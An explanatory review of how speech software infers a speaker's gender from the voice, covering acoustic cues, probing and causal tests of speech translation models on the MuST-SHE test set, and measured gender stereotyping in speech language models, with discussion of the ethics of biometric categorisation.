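# Inferring gender from the voice in automated decisions: ethical principles, law and accuracy

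## What can a machine tell from a voice, and what counts as a biometric trait?

In voice-based gender inference, software estimates a speaker's gender from the sound of their speech. Similar techniques estimate age, accent, emotion or health. All of these are voice-derived traits, meaning characteristics of the speaker inferred from the sound and not from the words. Gender estimates are useful in translation, for example. Suppose a woman says "I was born in Rome" to an app that translates into Italian. "Born" has one form in English, but Italian uses *nato* for a man and *nata* for a woman. The app must choose one, and her voice is the only evidence in the recording of which is correct.

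### How a voice carries cues to gender

Some of the cues are anatomical and some are habits. Source-filter theory, summarised in *Sequence variants affecting voice pitch in humans* (Gisladottir, Helgason and colleagues, 2023), explains the anatomical ones. The vocal folds, two bands of tissue in the larynx, vibrate as air passes between them and produce a buzz, the source. The throat, mouth and lips act as the filter, strengthening some frequencies in the buzz and weakening others. The rate at which the folds vibrate is the fundamental frequency, measured in hertz (cycles per second), and listeners hear it as pitch. At puberty testosterone enlarges the male larynx, and men end up with vocal folds about 16 mm long, against 10 mm in women, according to *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers*. Longer folds vibrate more slowly, so the fundamental frequency is typically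 about 120 Hz for men and 200 Hz for women.

Pitch varies considerably around these averages. Sydney Voice Lab's *Acoustic Analysis Normative Data Reference Sheet* (2025) gives a mean of 115 Hz for men, with a standard deviation of 21, and 199 Hz for women, with a standard deviation of 28. The figures come from *Speaking Fundamental Frequencies of Adult Speakers of Australian English* (2022), which analysed 244 women and 135 men reading a passage aloud. If pitch follows a bell curve in each group, a single dividing line misclassifies the same share of each group when it is the same number of standard deviations from both means: (t − 115)/21 = (199 − t)/28. That gives t = 151 Hz, about 1.7 standard deviations from each mean. Roughly 4% of the men would fall above the line and 4% of the women below it.

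The Australian researchers had left out speakers with known conditions that affect pitch, and everyday recordings are messier. *Assessment of Two Audio-Recording Methods for Remote Collection of Vocal Biomarkers* reports on remote recordings collected to look for signs of harm from smoking. Women reading aloud averaged 189 Hz (standard deviation 29) and men 123 Hz (28), and the same calculation puts 12% of each group on the wrong side of the dividing line. In phone interviews the averages were closer, at 171 Hz (36) for women and 133 Hz (42) for men, and the share on the wrong side rises to 31%. Errors in measuring pitch from phone audio probably account for part of that increase, but a translation app may have to work with audio that is no better. The non-binary speakers in the study averaged 157 Hz when reading, almost exactly on the dividing line.

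Pitch also changes with age. Among the Icelanders, women's reading pitch fell from 223 Hz in their twenties to 197 Hz at 60 and then held steady, while men's stayed at 124 Hz until about 60 and then rose to 136.5 Hz by 90. The gap between the sexes therefore shrank from about 99 Hz in young adulthood to about 61 Hz at 90.

Pitch comes from the source, while the filter determines the formants, the frequencies at which the vocal tract resonates. Speakers move their formants to make different vowels, but the overall spacing depends on the length of the tract. For a plain tube closed at one end, the resonances lie at F_n = (2n − 1)c/4L, where L is the length and c the speed of sound, so neighbouring formants are c/2L apart. *Resynthesis of Transmasculine Voices to Assess Gender Perception* (Groll, Dahl and colleagues, 2022) gives typical lengths of 17–18 cm for men and 14–14.5 cm for women. With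 c at about 350 metres per second, formants are 1,000 Hz apart in a 17.5 cm tube and about 1,200 Hz apart in a 14.5 cm tube. Formants remain a cue in whispered speech, which has no pitch because the vocal folds do not vibrate. *Voice gender diversity* (Rosi and McGettigan, 2025), a review of 45 studies, reports that the second formant then becomes a key predictor of the gender that listeners hear.

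Researchers disagree about how much each cue counts. Groll and colleagues cite a 2009 study by James Hillenbrand and Michael Clark, who altered recorded speech by computer, for the best-established result in the field, that changing pitch and formants together shifts listeners' judgements more than changing either alone. In other experiments, pitch mattered more than formants, or the two mattered equally. The length of the utterance also seems to matter. Listeners mostly relied on pitch when they heard isolated vowels, but when experimenters lowered the pitch of women's whole sentences into the male range, listeners still heard women. Leung, Oates and Chan (2018), in *Voice, Articulation, and Prosody Contribute to Listener Perceptions of Speaker Gender*, reviewed 38 articles and calculated that pitch explains 41.6% of the variance in perceived gender. Resonance, loudness, articulation and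 intonation also contributed, tempo and stress showed no significant link, and the findings on breathiness conflicted. Leung and colleagues warned of a significant risk of bias in the underlying studies, so the exact percentage is not very reliable, but pitch clearly leaves much of the variance unexplained.

A small experiment by Groll and colleagues had a similar result. They recorded sentences from three transmasculine speakers before testosterone treatment and again after about a year, and recombined the pitch, intonation and formants of the two recordings into 16 versions per speaker. Twenty listeners rated the gender of each version. Of the three features, only average pitch had a significant effect by itself, but something else in the recordings, which neither pitch nor formants captured, also shifted the ratings.

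Part of that remainder may be habit. Children are the best test case, because boys and girls do not yet differ in pitch. Cartei and Reby (2013), in *Effect of Formant Frequency Spacing on Perceived Gender in Pre-Pubertal Children's Voices*, note that adults can nevertheless usually tell a young child's sex by ear. They found that widening or narrowing the formant spacing of eight-year-olds' voices gradually shifted adults' judgements. Ford and Tabain recorded Australian children aged 5 to 13 and found that girls pronounce "s" and "sh" with more energy at high frequencies than boys do, although their vocal tracts are unlikely to differ. Adults show a similar but smaller effect. Weirich, Duran and Jannedy (2024), in *Gender and age based f0-variation in the German Plapper Corpus*, asked 1,522 Germans to read sentences into a phone app and rate themselves on a seven-point scale from very masculine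 to very feminine. Among both men and women, pitch was about 1.5 Hz higher for each step towards the feminine end. That is 9 Hz across the whole scale, compared with a gap of 77 Hz between young men and young women, so self-image has a small effect on pitch and anatomy accounts for most of the gap. Culture also has an influence. Earlier research that they cite found a smaller difference between the sexes in Sweden than in Germany, because Swedish women spoke at a lower pitch.

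### Explicit classifiers and implicit encoding

A system can infer a speaker's gender in two ways. The direct way is an explicit classifier. A developer collects recordings, labels each with a gender, measures features such as pitch and formants, and fits a function that turns the features of a new recording into a probability for each label. The dividing line at 151 Hz is a very crude example. Phoneticians had built statistical classifiers of this kind by the early 1990s, and a neural network can now replace the hand-picked measurements. The developer knows that such a system infers gender, because that is its purpose. What it infers depends on the labels. The classifier estimates how a voice sounds to annotators if they labelled the recordings by ear, or what speakers with similar voices tend to say about themselves if the speakers stated their own gender.

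A system can also learn to tell gender from a voice without anyone intending it. Engineers train a speech translation model on pairs of English audio and, for instance, Italian text. In those pairs, women's voices go with *nata* and men's with *nato*, the feminine and masculine forms of "born". Encoding the difference between the voices in its internal states helps the model make fewer errors, so training can favour it. The finished model has no output marked "gender" and no component built to detect it, and its developers may not know that the information is there.

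Researchers can test whether a speech model encodes a speaker's gender by training a probe, a small classifier, to recover it from the model's internal states while leaving the model itself unchanged. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, applied this method to three translation models. The encoder of such a model, the part that processes the audio, turns a recording into a sequence of vectors X = ⟨x₁, …, x_L⟩, whose length varies with the recording. The probe reduces this sequence to one answer, "she" or "he", using a single trainable vector q, the query. It computes two projections of the sequence, K = XW_K and V = XW_V, then compares q with each row of K to get a weight for each position in the recording, a = softmax(Kq/√d), where d is the size of the vectors. The weighted sum o = aᵀV then passes through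 one linear layer, which produces a probability for each answer. The researchers kept the probe simple because a powerful one can find accidental patterns that have little to do with what the model encodes. They also used different speakers for training and testing so that the probe could not succeed by memorising individual voices.

The labels were the pronouns that the speakers had declared for themselves. On a scale where guessing scores about 50 and perfection 100, the probe reached 92 on a conventional model trained as a single whole on translated speech. The two newer models each joined a speech encoder to a text translation system through an adapter, which compresses the encoder's output into a form the text system can take. The probe's score fell from 90 before the adapter to 60 after it in ZeroSwot, and from 76 to 60 in SeamlessM4T. So how much gender information a speech model encodes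 depends on how engineers assembled it, and a component they added for other reasons can remove most of that information. The probe's weights also showed that the models store gender mainly in the early part of the sequence.

A low probe score may mean that the information is absent or only that the probe is too weak to find it. When Fucci and colleagues tried simpler probes on the same kinds of states, one that kept only the largest value in each dimension averaged 60, while their own probe averaged 86. A high score shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To check whether it does, researchers have to look at the output or use a stricter technique called amnesic probing, in which they delete the information from the internal states and see whether the output changes.

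### Other traits

Software can estimate several traits besides gender from speech. In October 2026 Live Science's *Your voice may reveal how fast you're aging* described a "speech clock" that estimates a person's age. Among nearly 3,000 Spanish-speaking adults, those whose estimated age exceeded their real age were more likely to have cognitive problems or dementia. The tool analyses hundreds of patterns in speech and language, so its estimate does not rest on sound alone, and nobody has yet tested it over time or in other languages. Speech models also contain information about accent, which Prasad and Jyothi looked for in speech recognition systems in 2020 using probes. People also change their pitch to express emotion, and emotion software can measure those changes.

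Health estimates based on the voice can depend on the speaker's gender. *Characterizing stroke-affected speech using F0 and duration-based features* compared stroke patients in their forties with healthy people of the same age. Women who had had a stroke spoke at a lower median pitch than healthy women, while men who had had one spoke at a marginally higher median pitch than healthy men. Software that looked for signs of stroke in pitch would have to know the speaker's sex to tell whether a higher or a lower pitch was the warning sign.

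A link between voice and a trait across a large group may still reveal almost nothing about one speaker. Gisladottir and colleagues found that higher pitch is associated with higher blood pressure, and with thousands of participants the result narrowly passed a strict significance test. But the correlation was 0.06, which means pitch accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in blood pressure. A single recording can reveal much more about gender than about most other traits inferred from the voice.

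### Identity, category and purpose

All of these estimates involve biometric data in the broad sense, meaning data produced by technical processing of a person's bodily or behavioural characteristics, though legal definitions differ on whether such data must also be able to identify the person. A pitch of 199 Hz cannot identify a speaker because a great many women share it, but a bank might recognise a customer on the phone by a voiceprint, a numerical pattern that singles out one speaker. Biometric identification uses such data to establish who someone is, while biometric categorisation assigns someone to a group without establishing who they are, as a gender classifier does. A translation model that encodes gender only implicitly is harder to place, because it does not assign anyone to a named group but its output can still differ by group.

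Software that categorises by gender may be estimating sex, declared gender or perceived voice gender. Barreda and Assmann (2021) use "sex" for biological and anatomical characteristics and "gender" for the practices by which people maintain social categories such as male and female. The anatomical cues in a voice relate most directly to sex. Declared gender is what a person states about themselves, including the pronouns or grammatical forms they use. Perceived voice gender is what a listener or classifier assigns on hearing the voice. Groll and colleagues call this kind of attribution inherently problematic because it often rests on stereotypes. The three agree for most speakers but differ for some, including transgender people. *Nata* is right for the woman in the example because she calls herself a woman, though the app's only evidence of that is her voice.

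It also matters what a system uses its estimate for. Choosing between *nato* and *nata* is a decision about wording, and a wrong choice misdescribes the speaker. Hiring, credit and care involve decisions about a person. If software for screening job interviews scored women's voices lower, or a care service used a speech clock to decide which callers needed help first, the trait would affect what people receive. Fucci and colleagues draw a related line between representational harms, such as making women less visible, and allocational harms, such as unequal service. The two distinctions do not match exactly. An app that keeps giving women masculine forms makes an error of wording each time, but over many conversations it also serves women worse than men, which Fucci and colleagues count as an allocational harm. A user who reads no Italian may not find out, because only the person she is talking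 to can tell that the sentence is wrong.

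## How much does the speaker's voice help in translating gender?

English marks a person's gender in pronouns such as "she" and in some nouns, such as "boy" and "actress". French, Italian and Spanish also mark it on many other nouns, on adjectives and articles, and on some verb forms, all of which have to agree. "I am a good teacher" has no gender in English, but a French translation needs either *un bon enseignant* or *une bonne enseignante*. Rephrasing sometimes avoids the choice. For example, an Italian translation of "to make sure" can use the verb *assicurarmi* instead of the adjective *sicuro* or *sicura*. However, translation models rarely produce neutral wording unprompted.

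The two main designs of speech translation system differ in whether the speaker's voice is still available during translation. A cascade system transcribes the speech, and a separate program then translates the transcript. A man and a woman who say "I am a good teacher" produce the same transcript, so the voice's cue to gender is lost even when the transcription is perfect. A direct system translates straight from the audio, so the voice can influence every word of the output.

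Cascades were nonetheless the most reliable systems overall in *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025), which compared 22 systems over 13 language pairs. The newest speech language models (language models that accept audio) matched or beat them in some settings. The study's gender tests compared overall quality for male and female speakers and checked gender that is clear from a sentence's wording. They do not show which systems choose the right form when the only clue is the speaker's voice.

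### A test set built for the question

Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues (2020), in *Gender in Danger?*, made the first systematic test of whether direct systems use the voice. They built a test set called MuST-SHE from recordings of TED talks. Each item consists of a recording, its transcript and a human translation, and contains at least one English word without gender that needs one in the target language. The first release had 2,136 items in Italian and French from 273 speakers. The researchers later added Spanish, and the dataset's own page, FBK's *MuST-SHE*, now counts 3,367 items from 295 speakers. (FBK is Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute.)

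The items fall into two categories. In Category 1, the speakers talk about themselves and only the voice indicates their gender, as in "I was born and brought up in Mumbai". In Category 2, a pronoun, a name or a noun such as "women" indicates the gender, and in about half of these items the speaker and the person described differ in gender. The set has roughly equal numbers of feminine and masculine items, so a system that always chose the masculine would get about half of them right. It would score higher on talks in general, where men speak more.

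For every correct translation, the researchers wrote a wrong one that differs only in gender. For example, they paired *Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai* with *Sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai*. They first scored each system's output against both versions with BLEU, a standard measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference. BLEU was too coarse a measure, because only about 2,000 of the 30,000 words in the set carry the relevant gender marking. On Italian, the direct system and the cascade both scored 1.8 points higher on the correct version than on the wrong one. The researchers then counted the gendered words directly.

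Later studies split that count into two measures, following *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (2020). Suppose a test set has N annotated words, and a system produces C of them in the correct gender and W in the wrong one. Then

coverage = (C + W) / N

gender accuracy = C / (C + W)

When the system mistranslates a word or replaces it with a synonym, coverage falls but accuracy is not affected. Accuracy therefore measures only how often the system gets the gender right when it produces the expected word.

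The same conversion makes the 2020 results easier to compare with later ones. In Italian, the direct system gave 26.7% of the words that women used about themselves the correct feminine form and 27.2% the wrong masculine form, so its coverage was about 54% and its accuracy about 50%. The cascade's accuracy on the same words was about 32%.

The two systems had very different training data, so the higher figure does not by itself show that the direct system used the voice. Comparing how each system treated women and men gives better evidence. The cascade, which had no access to the voices, used feminine forms for 32% of the checkable words about female speakers and 23% of those about male speakers. That small difference must come from hints in the wording or from chance. The direct system used feminine forms for 50% of the words about women and 13% of those about men. In French, the figures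 were 46% and 14% for the direct system and 35% and 21% for the cascade. The voice clearly affected the direct system's output, although women still got the wrong form about half the time.

Bentivogli and colleagues also tested a cascade that received each speaker's gender as a label, and it beat both the plain cascade and the direct system on Category 1. On Category 2, where the wording indicates the gender, the plain cascade did better than the direct system on feminine forms. Adding the label made the cascade slightly worse on Category 2, probably because the speaker's gender is irrelevant, and sometimes misleading, when the sentence is about someone else. The speaker's voice is useful for translating words about the speaker but can make other translations less accurate.

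### Newer models, better translation, worse gender

Five years later, Fucci and colleagues used the Category 1 items to compare the three models whose internal states they had probed: a conventional encoder-decoder and two models with adapters, SeamlessM4T and ZeroSwot. Each model translated from English into Spanish, French and Italian, and the researchers checked the output against the speakers' declared pronouns. The table gives averages over the three languages. The probes were tested on MuST-SHE speakers, using the states that reach the translating part of each model; guessing would score about 50. COMET is an automatic score for overall translation quality.

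| Model | Probe score | Gender accuracy, women | Gender accuracy, men | Coverage | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T | 54 | 14.33% | 90.25% | 62% | 80.4 |
| ZeroSwot | 61 | 50.69% | 74.90% | 68% | 83.9 |
| Encoder-decoder | 95 | 78.53% | 92.25% | 58% | 74.8 |

The paper gives the encoder-decoder's average for men as 87.62% in its text but 92.25% in its table. The table must be right, because 92.25 is the mean of the three language scores beside it (90.94, 91.34 and 94.47).

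SeamlessM4T used feminine forms for 14% of the words about women and 10% of those about men, so it defaulted to masculine forms almost regardless of the speaker. The two rates were 51% and 25% for ZeroSwot, and 79% and 8% for the encoder-decoder. The encoder-decoder was the most accurate for both groups, so its higher accuracy for women did not come at men's expense.

Across the three models and three languages, accuracy rose almost linearly with the probe score (R² = 0.99, meaning that a straight line accounts for 99% of the variation in accuracy). Fucci and colleagues conclude that models which encode the speaker's gender better also translate it better. The evidence is weaker than the R² suggests, because it rests on nine points from only three models. All six points from the newer models have probe scores between 51 and 62, while the three from the older model lie between 93 and 97, and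 a line through two separate clusters almost always fits well. The models also differ in size, training data and training method, any of which could affect both scores. The researchers note that correlation does not imply causation.

The two newer models translate better overall, by 6 to 9 COMET points, but do worse on gender. A developer who looked only at the quality score would choose ZeroSwot and might not notice the problem. Some automatic metrics would not reveal it even if the developer used them to test gender alone. Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, tested metrics that need no reference translation on 1,612 pairs of MuST-SHE translations that differed in the speaker's gender. COMETKiwi, the usual text-based metric, scored the correct version higher in 55% to 62% of pairs, depending on the language. Two metrics with access to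 the audio did no better than chance.

Gender accuracy ignores every word outside coverage, which was about 40% of the total. One of Fucci's co-authors therefore checked the Italian output for those words by hand. Between 43% and 65% of the cases, depending on the model, still contained a gendered word about the speaker, such as *stupito* for "amazed" where the reference had *stupefatto*. Including these cases changed accuracy by less than three points. In one of them, SeamlessM4T translated a woman's "I'm exhausted, and I'm numb" as *Sono esausta e sono sordo*. The first adjective is feminine, but the second is masculine and means "deaf".

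Even the encoder-decoder model translated gender much less accurately than the probe could read it from the model's states. In 33 Spanish, 33 French and 38 Italian cases, the probe correctly recovered "she" but the translation was masculine. The opposite error, a feminine form for a man whom the probe had classified correctly, occurred only two to four times per language. Many of the errors involved occupations. One woman who described herself as a researcher and a professor was translated into Italian as *ricercatrice*, which is feminine, and *professore*, which is masculine. A goalkeeper and a "bridge builder" were also translated as masculine. The voice is only one influence on the output, and stereotypes about the words can outweigh it. Similarly, outside translation, Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) found in *Voice or Stereotype?* that five models that take in and produce speech judged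 a speaker's gender by the topic and not by the voice.

### Whether the voice causes the choice

To find out whether the voice actually drives the choice, researchers have to change the audio and see whether the translation changes with it. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, developed a way to do this. A speech model receives a recording as a spectrogram, a map of how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. The researchers divided the map into small patches, blanked out a random selection of them, and recorded how the probabilities of the two gendered forms changed. They repeated this 20,000 times for each recording. If t is the form the model produced (say *curiosa*, "curious" in the feminine) and f is its alternative (*curioso*), the score for each run is

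S = p(t) / (p(t) + p(f)) − p̃(t) / (p̃(t) + p̃(f))

where p is the probability with the full audio and p̃ the probability with patches missing. Averaging the scores of all the runs in which a patch was missing gives the importance of that patch. The ratio matters here. If blanking a patch halves the probability of both *curiosa* and *curioso*, the model has become less certain of the word but not of its gender, and S is zero. A simpler score, which subtracts the change in one probability from the change in the other, mostly picked out patches that the model needed to recognise the word at all.

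The researchers then deleted the highest-ranked patches and translated again. With the encoder-decoder from the Fucci study, deleting the top 5% made more than 70% of the originally feminine French words that still appeared in the output masculine, and over 60% in Spanish and Italian. Masculine words changed to feminine much less often, and in French the rate levelled off at about 30%. Conti and colleagues conjecture that the model defaults to the masculine when it lacks evidence, so there is no patch whose removal would undo it.

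Two months later, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*. They studied that encoder-decoder again, along with a set of models whose encoders have a newer design called the Conformer. Developers had trained all of them on the same collection of TED talks, so the researchers could also examine the training data. The masculine form accounted for about 70% of the occurrences of the relevant words in that data. But the encoder-decoder did not just copy the more common form of each word, since between 85% and 92% of the feminine forms it produced were of words that appeared more often in the masculine during training.

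They then tested the decoder, the half of the model that writes the translation, on its own by replacing all information about the audio with zeros. It gave the masculine form 73% to 81% of the probability on average, depending on the language, so it exaggerated the imbalance in the data. The audio could override this. When one woman said "become", for example, 57% of the training examples were masculine (*diventato*) and the decoder alone gave the masculine 85% of the probability, but with the audio the model gave the feminine *diventata* 99%.

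Deleting up to 20% of the audio patches flipped 52% to 67% of the encoder-decoder's feminine forms, but only 19% to 25% of its masculine ones. The flips are good evidence that the audio determined the gender in those cases, because the English words gave no other clear indication of it. The cause of the remaining choices is unclear.

The deleted patches also show which part of the voice mattered. The highest scores were in the range of the first two formants, although engineers had assumed that translation models rely on pitch. The peaks were at higher frequencies for feminine forms than for masculine ones, as they are in speech. Pitch may still contribute, since nearly every successful deletion included at least one patch in the pitch range. A system that disguises a speaker's gender by shifting only pitch would probably leave much of the cue in place.

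The word "I" mattered most. It had the highest score in 36% to 46% of the flipped cases, or 43% to 54% counting "my", "me" and similar words. In text, a translation program can infer the gender of "student" in "she is a student" from the pronoun. "I" has no gender on paper, but in a recording it carries the speaker's voice, and the encoder-decoder seems to have learned to treat it as a gendered pronoun. Deleting the patches over "I" removes both the word and the voice, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. Replacing the voice while keeping the words would separate their effects.

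### How far the correlation holds up

These experiments support the causal reading of the 2025 correlation for the model that did best. They also complicate Fucci and colleagues' explanation for the other models, which was that adapters erase the speaker's gender. The Conformer models have no adapter and were trained on the same data as the older model. Yet their accuracy for women was only 39% in Spanish, 50% in French and 46% in Italian, and for men 73% to 77%. Their output followed the decoder's own bias more closely than the older model's did, and "I" and similar words had the highest score in fewer than a fifth of flipped cases. A larger Conformer with far more training data, which Conti and colleagues tested in *The Unheard Alternative*, reached 53% for women in Spanish. So something other than an adapter can also prevent a model from using the voice. Nobody in these studies probed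 the Conformers, so it is unclear whether they fail to encode gender or encode it and make little use of it.

There is evidence for the second possibility. Züfle and colleagues trained probes on models that score translations, some built on the speech recogniser Whisper and others on a speech language model. The probes recovered the speaker's gender with high accuracy, but the models' scores did not reflect it. The researchers attribute this to training data that almost never rewards attention to the voice. Scoring a translation is a different task from producing one, however. Models built on another encoder, SONAR, retained almost no gender information, probably because SONAR is trained to represent sentences with the same meaning similarly, whoever says them. Adapters that map speech into the space of a text translation system may lose gender information for the same reason.

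Training data probably explains much of the rest. Bansal, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems*, point out that developers usually cannot afford human translations of tens of thousands of hours of speech, so they run the transcripts through a text translation program. That program has no access to the voices and mostly outputs masculine forms. A direct system built from its output is trained on women's voices paired with masculine forms such as *nato*, and so learns to ignore the voice. Bansal and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, had trained a direct model this way on about 75,000 hours of speech. Its gender accuracy for women was 10.12% in Spanish and 8.81% in Italian, against 98.55% and 96.61% for men.

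To correct this, they selected 2 million training sentences containing words such as "I" and "my" and had GPT-4 rewrite the translations to match the speaker's gender, changing nothing else. They then continued training the model on a mix of corrected and ordinary sentences. They also added a penalty that pushed the encoder to predict the speaker's gender at every moment of the recording, which in effect builds an explicit gender classifier into the training. Accuracy for women rose to 87.05% in Spanish and 84.72% in Italian, while accuracy for men fell by less than two points. Overall quality stayed about the same and improved for women's sentences.

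This is the clearest measure of how much the voice helps, because the model is largely the same before and after, and the gain is more than 75 points. It is also in some tension with a remark in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* that rebalancing the training data may not be enough. Bansal's model did better for women than any other system here that used only the voice, but it still got about one in seven of women's forms wrong, on clear recordings of practised public speakers. Results would probably be worse on everyday phone audio.

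### Researchers who decline to recommend it

Fucci and colleagues conclude that models that encode gender are fairer to women, contrary to a common view in language technology that removing gender information makes a system fairer. But they also write that basing automatic decisions on biometric markers conflicts with established ethical principles, and that they "do not necessarily advocate" using vocal features to choose grammatical gender. The choice may not match the speaker's gender identity, and they name transgender people, children and people with vocal impairments as most at risk. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* does not advocate inferring gender from the voice at all, because doing so risks treating gender as a biological fact about the body. Bansal and colleagues accept that using the voice does not work for everyone, and their second model lets users set the gender themselves.

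The people these researchers list do not all face the same risk. A transgender woman with a low voice would probably get masculine forms from a model that follows the voice, but a model with a masculine default would give her the same forms. She may still object more to a system that judges her voice than to one that ignores it. Translations get worse for men and boys whose voices sound feminine, including some transgender men, because the masculine default was right for them. How many there are, and how often a model would get them wrong, is unknown. MuST-SHE labels speakers only as "she" or "he", so accuracy scores based on it do not show how the models treat transgender speakers as a group, and they leave out non-binary people.

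## Do voice assistants treat speakers differently by gender?

A voice assistant usually does not need the speaker's gender to recommend a restaurant or summarise a meeting, though a translation app may need it to choose a word. But many assistants now run on speech language models, which receive the cues to gender in the voice anyway. To see how the models respond to those cues, researchers play them the same words in men's and women's voices and compare the answers.

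### The same question in eight voices

*Acoustic-Based Gender Differentiation in Speech-Aware Language Models* (Choi, Seol and colleagues, 2025) tested six models of the LLaMA-Omni family, which connect the encoder of the speech recogniser Whisper to a text language model. A speech synthesiser read 1,151 questions in four male and four female voices, which made 9,208 clips. The models received each question as speech and its two possible answers as text. Gender is irrelevant to 402 of the questions, which cover topics such as films and restaurants. In another 449, one answer fits a stereotype of men and the other a stereotype of women. In the remaining 300, such as "What are my sex chromosomes?", the right answer depends on the speaker.

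The first measure is the overlap between the answers given to male and female voices, where 1 means identical answers and 0 means no answers in common. Average overlap was 0.91 to 0.95 when gender was irrelevant and 0.83 to 0.94 when the right answer depended on it. So even when the voice might have been useful, as in questions about the speaker's chromosomes, the models mostly gave men and women the same answers.

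The second measure is Δ, the share of male voices that received the male-associated answer minus the share of female voices that received the female-associated one. With only two answers, this is the same as

Δ = p(M | male voice) + p(M | female voice) − 1

where M is the male-associated answer. Δ therefore shows how often a model picks that answer whoever is speaking, and (1 + Δ)/2 is its average share. On the stereotype questions Δ ranged from 0.17 to 0.62 in five models, so they chose the male-associated answer about 59% to 81% of the time. The paper's text extends this to all six models, but its table gives the 3-billion-parameter model a Δ of 0.04, which is not significant. A preference of this kind is a bias in what the models say, but it is not unequal treatment of speakers, because women and men get the same skewed answers.

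Choi and colleagues attribute the preference to Whisper by a process of elimination. When they put the questions in writing to the text models on which LLaMA-Omni is built, two leaned towards male-associated answers, three towards female-associated ones, and one towards neither. The speech versions, which all use Whisper, nearly all leaned male. But the developers had also trained each text model further to work with speech, and the researchers tested no version with a different encoder, so Whisper is a plausible cause that nobody has tested directly. The preference also depended on the answer options. When the researchers added "Cannot be determined", Δ for the 8-billion-parameter model went from 0.38 to −0.32, and only two of the six models still leaned significantly male. Making the voices gender-ambiguous hardly changed Δ, so the speaker's gender is evidently not the cause.

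### Asking a model to describe the speaker

The voice matters much more when the question is about the person speaking. Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, tested eight models on 1,370 clips of everyday speech, 970 from real speakers with British or American accents and 400 synthetic. Every woman's clip had a counterpart in which a man said the same words, with a similar accent, length and age. For each clip the model had to choose which of two terms better described the speaker, such as "logical" or "emotional", or "lawyer" or "legal assistant". There were 12 pairs of adjectives and 12 pairs of professions. The score is a log odds ratio,

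LOR = log [ N(m, M) · N(f, F) / ( N(f, M) · N(m, F) ) ]

where N(m, M) is the number of times male speakers received male-stereotyped terms, N(f, M) the number of times female speakers did, and so on. Zero means that the voice made no difference.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest scores, 0.63 for professions and 0.34 for adjectives. A model would score 0.63 if it gave men and women the term stereotyped for their own gender 58% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2-Audio scored between 0.16 and 0.37. OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio had small but statistically significant scores of 0.09 and 0.05, and three models showed no significant effect.

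Nearly all the models showed a significant bias when they heard a man and a woman say the same thing and had to assign them roles, including models that had shown none with single clips. In one scenario, the speakers are a young married couple, and the model decides who should lead a workshop on home topics and who should lead one on professional topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.54 in this group of scenarios, on a scale where 0 is no bias and 1 is a stereotyped choice every time. It therefore made the stereotyped choice, such as giving the woman the home workshop, about 77% of the time.

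Holtermann and colleagues also asked the models to name each speaker's gender, and accuracy ranged from 36% for Llama-Omni to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The more accurate models had higher bias scores, and the researchers conclude that as models learn to detect gender they begin to discriminate by it. The evidence for this is limited because the study tested only seven models. Some link is inevitable, since a model that cannot distinguish the voices cannot treat them differently. The larger models were also generally both more accurate and more biased. Llama-Omni further complicates the conclusion, because it showed a bias in the paired format although it usually failed to name the speaker's gender.

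To compare voice with text, the researchers gave the models written transcripts with a typically male or female name in front. In the four models they report on, the voice had a stronger effect than the name, by an average of 0.14 for professions and 0.11 for adjectives (these figures follow the paper's table; its text swaps them). GPT-4o Audio was the exception, scoring 0.40 with names and 0.09 with voices for professions. Transcribing the speech first would therefore not protect a user whose name the assistant knows.

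The models tended to give more female-stereotyped answers as the speaker's pitch rose. Holtermann and colleagues sorted the clips into eight groups by pitch. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the female-stereotyped profession for 50% of the lowest voices (84 to 104 Hz) and 68% of the highest (above 208 Hz). All eight models showed a significant difference of this kind, even those without a significant gender bias, so a man with a high voice or a woman with a low one may also get different answers. When the researchers lowered the highest voices to the pitch of the lowest, Gemini's rate of female-stereotyped adjectives fell from 61% to 47%, the same as for naturally low voices. Software that lowers pitch often lowers the formants too, so the change may not be due to pitch alone.

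### Open-ended requests

*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on tasks closer to ordinary use than asking whether a speaker sounds like a lawyer, and let them answer freely. The recordings were of 91 actors, 48 men and 43 women, each reading the same 12 neutral sentences in six emotional styles. The tasks were to write a short story for the speaker, suggest hobbies, assess the speaker as a job candidate, cast the speaker in a drama, and profile them as a customer in a luxury shop. A separate language model then extracted attributes such as occupation or hobby from each answer, and a human checker agreed with 97.2% of a sample of its extractions.

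For two groups, the bias score reduces to

100 × ½ Σ_v | P_f(v) − P_m(v) |

where P_f(v) and P_m(v) are the shares of answers to women and men that contain the attribute v. It is the percentage of one group's answers that would have to change for the two groups to match. The score for a task is the average over its attributes.

| Task | Average score over 12 models | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
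| Hobby advice | 14.0 | 45.9 |
| Story | 12.1 | 38.0 |
| Shop customer | 10.6 | 28.8 |
| Casting | 6.1 | 22.2 |
| Job candidate | 1.9 | 7.1 |

DeSTA, the model with the highest score for hobby advice, suggested cooking, baking and yoga more often to women and hiking, martial arts and musical instruments more often to men. Its stories included more nurses and waitresses when the voice was a woman's and more mechanics when it was a man's. Lin and colleagues write that at a score of 46 the two groups' answers barely overlap. By their own formula the overlap is 54%, though that still leaves a large difference for recordings with the same words.

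The low score for job candidates is weak evidence of equal treatment, because most models rated nearly everyone as averagely competent and worth average pay, which leaves little room for a gap. The actors also read neutral sentences instead of answering interview questions. In addition, two of the prompts encourage the model to use the voice. The hobby prompt calls for suggestions based on "the implicit context from the audio", and the story prompt requires the model to state the main character's gender. A model that gives the character the speaker's gender and then a stereotyped job would score high without drawing any conclusion about the speaker's own work. An assistant whose instructions don't mention the speaker might treat men and women more similarly.

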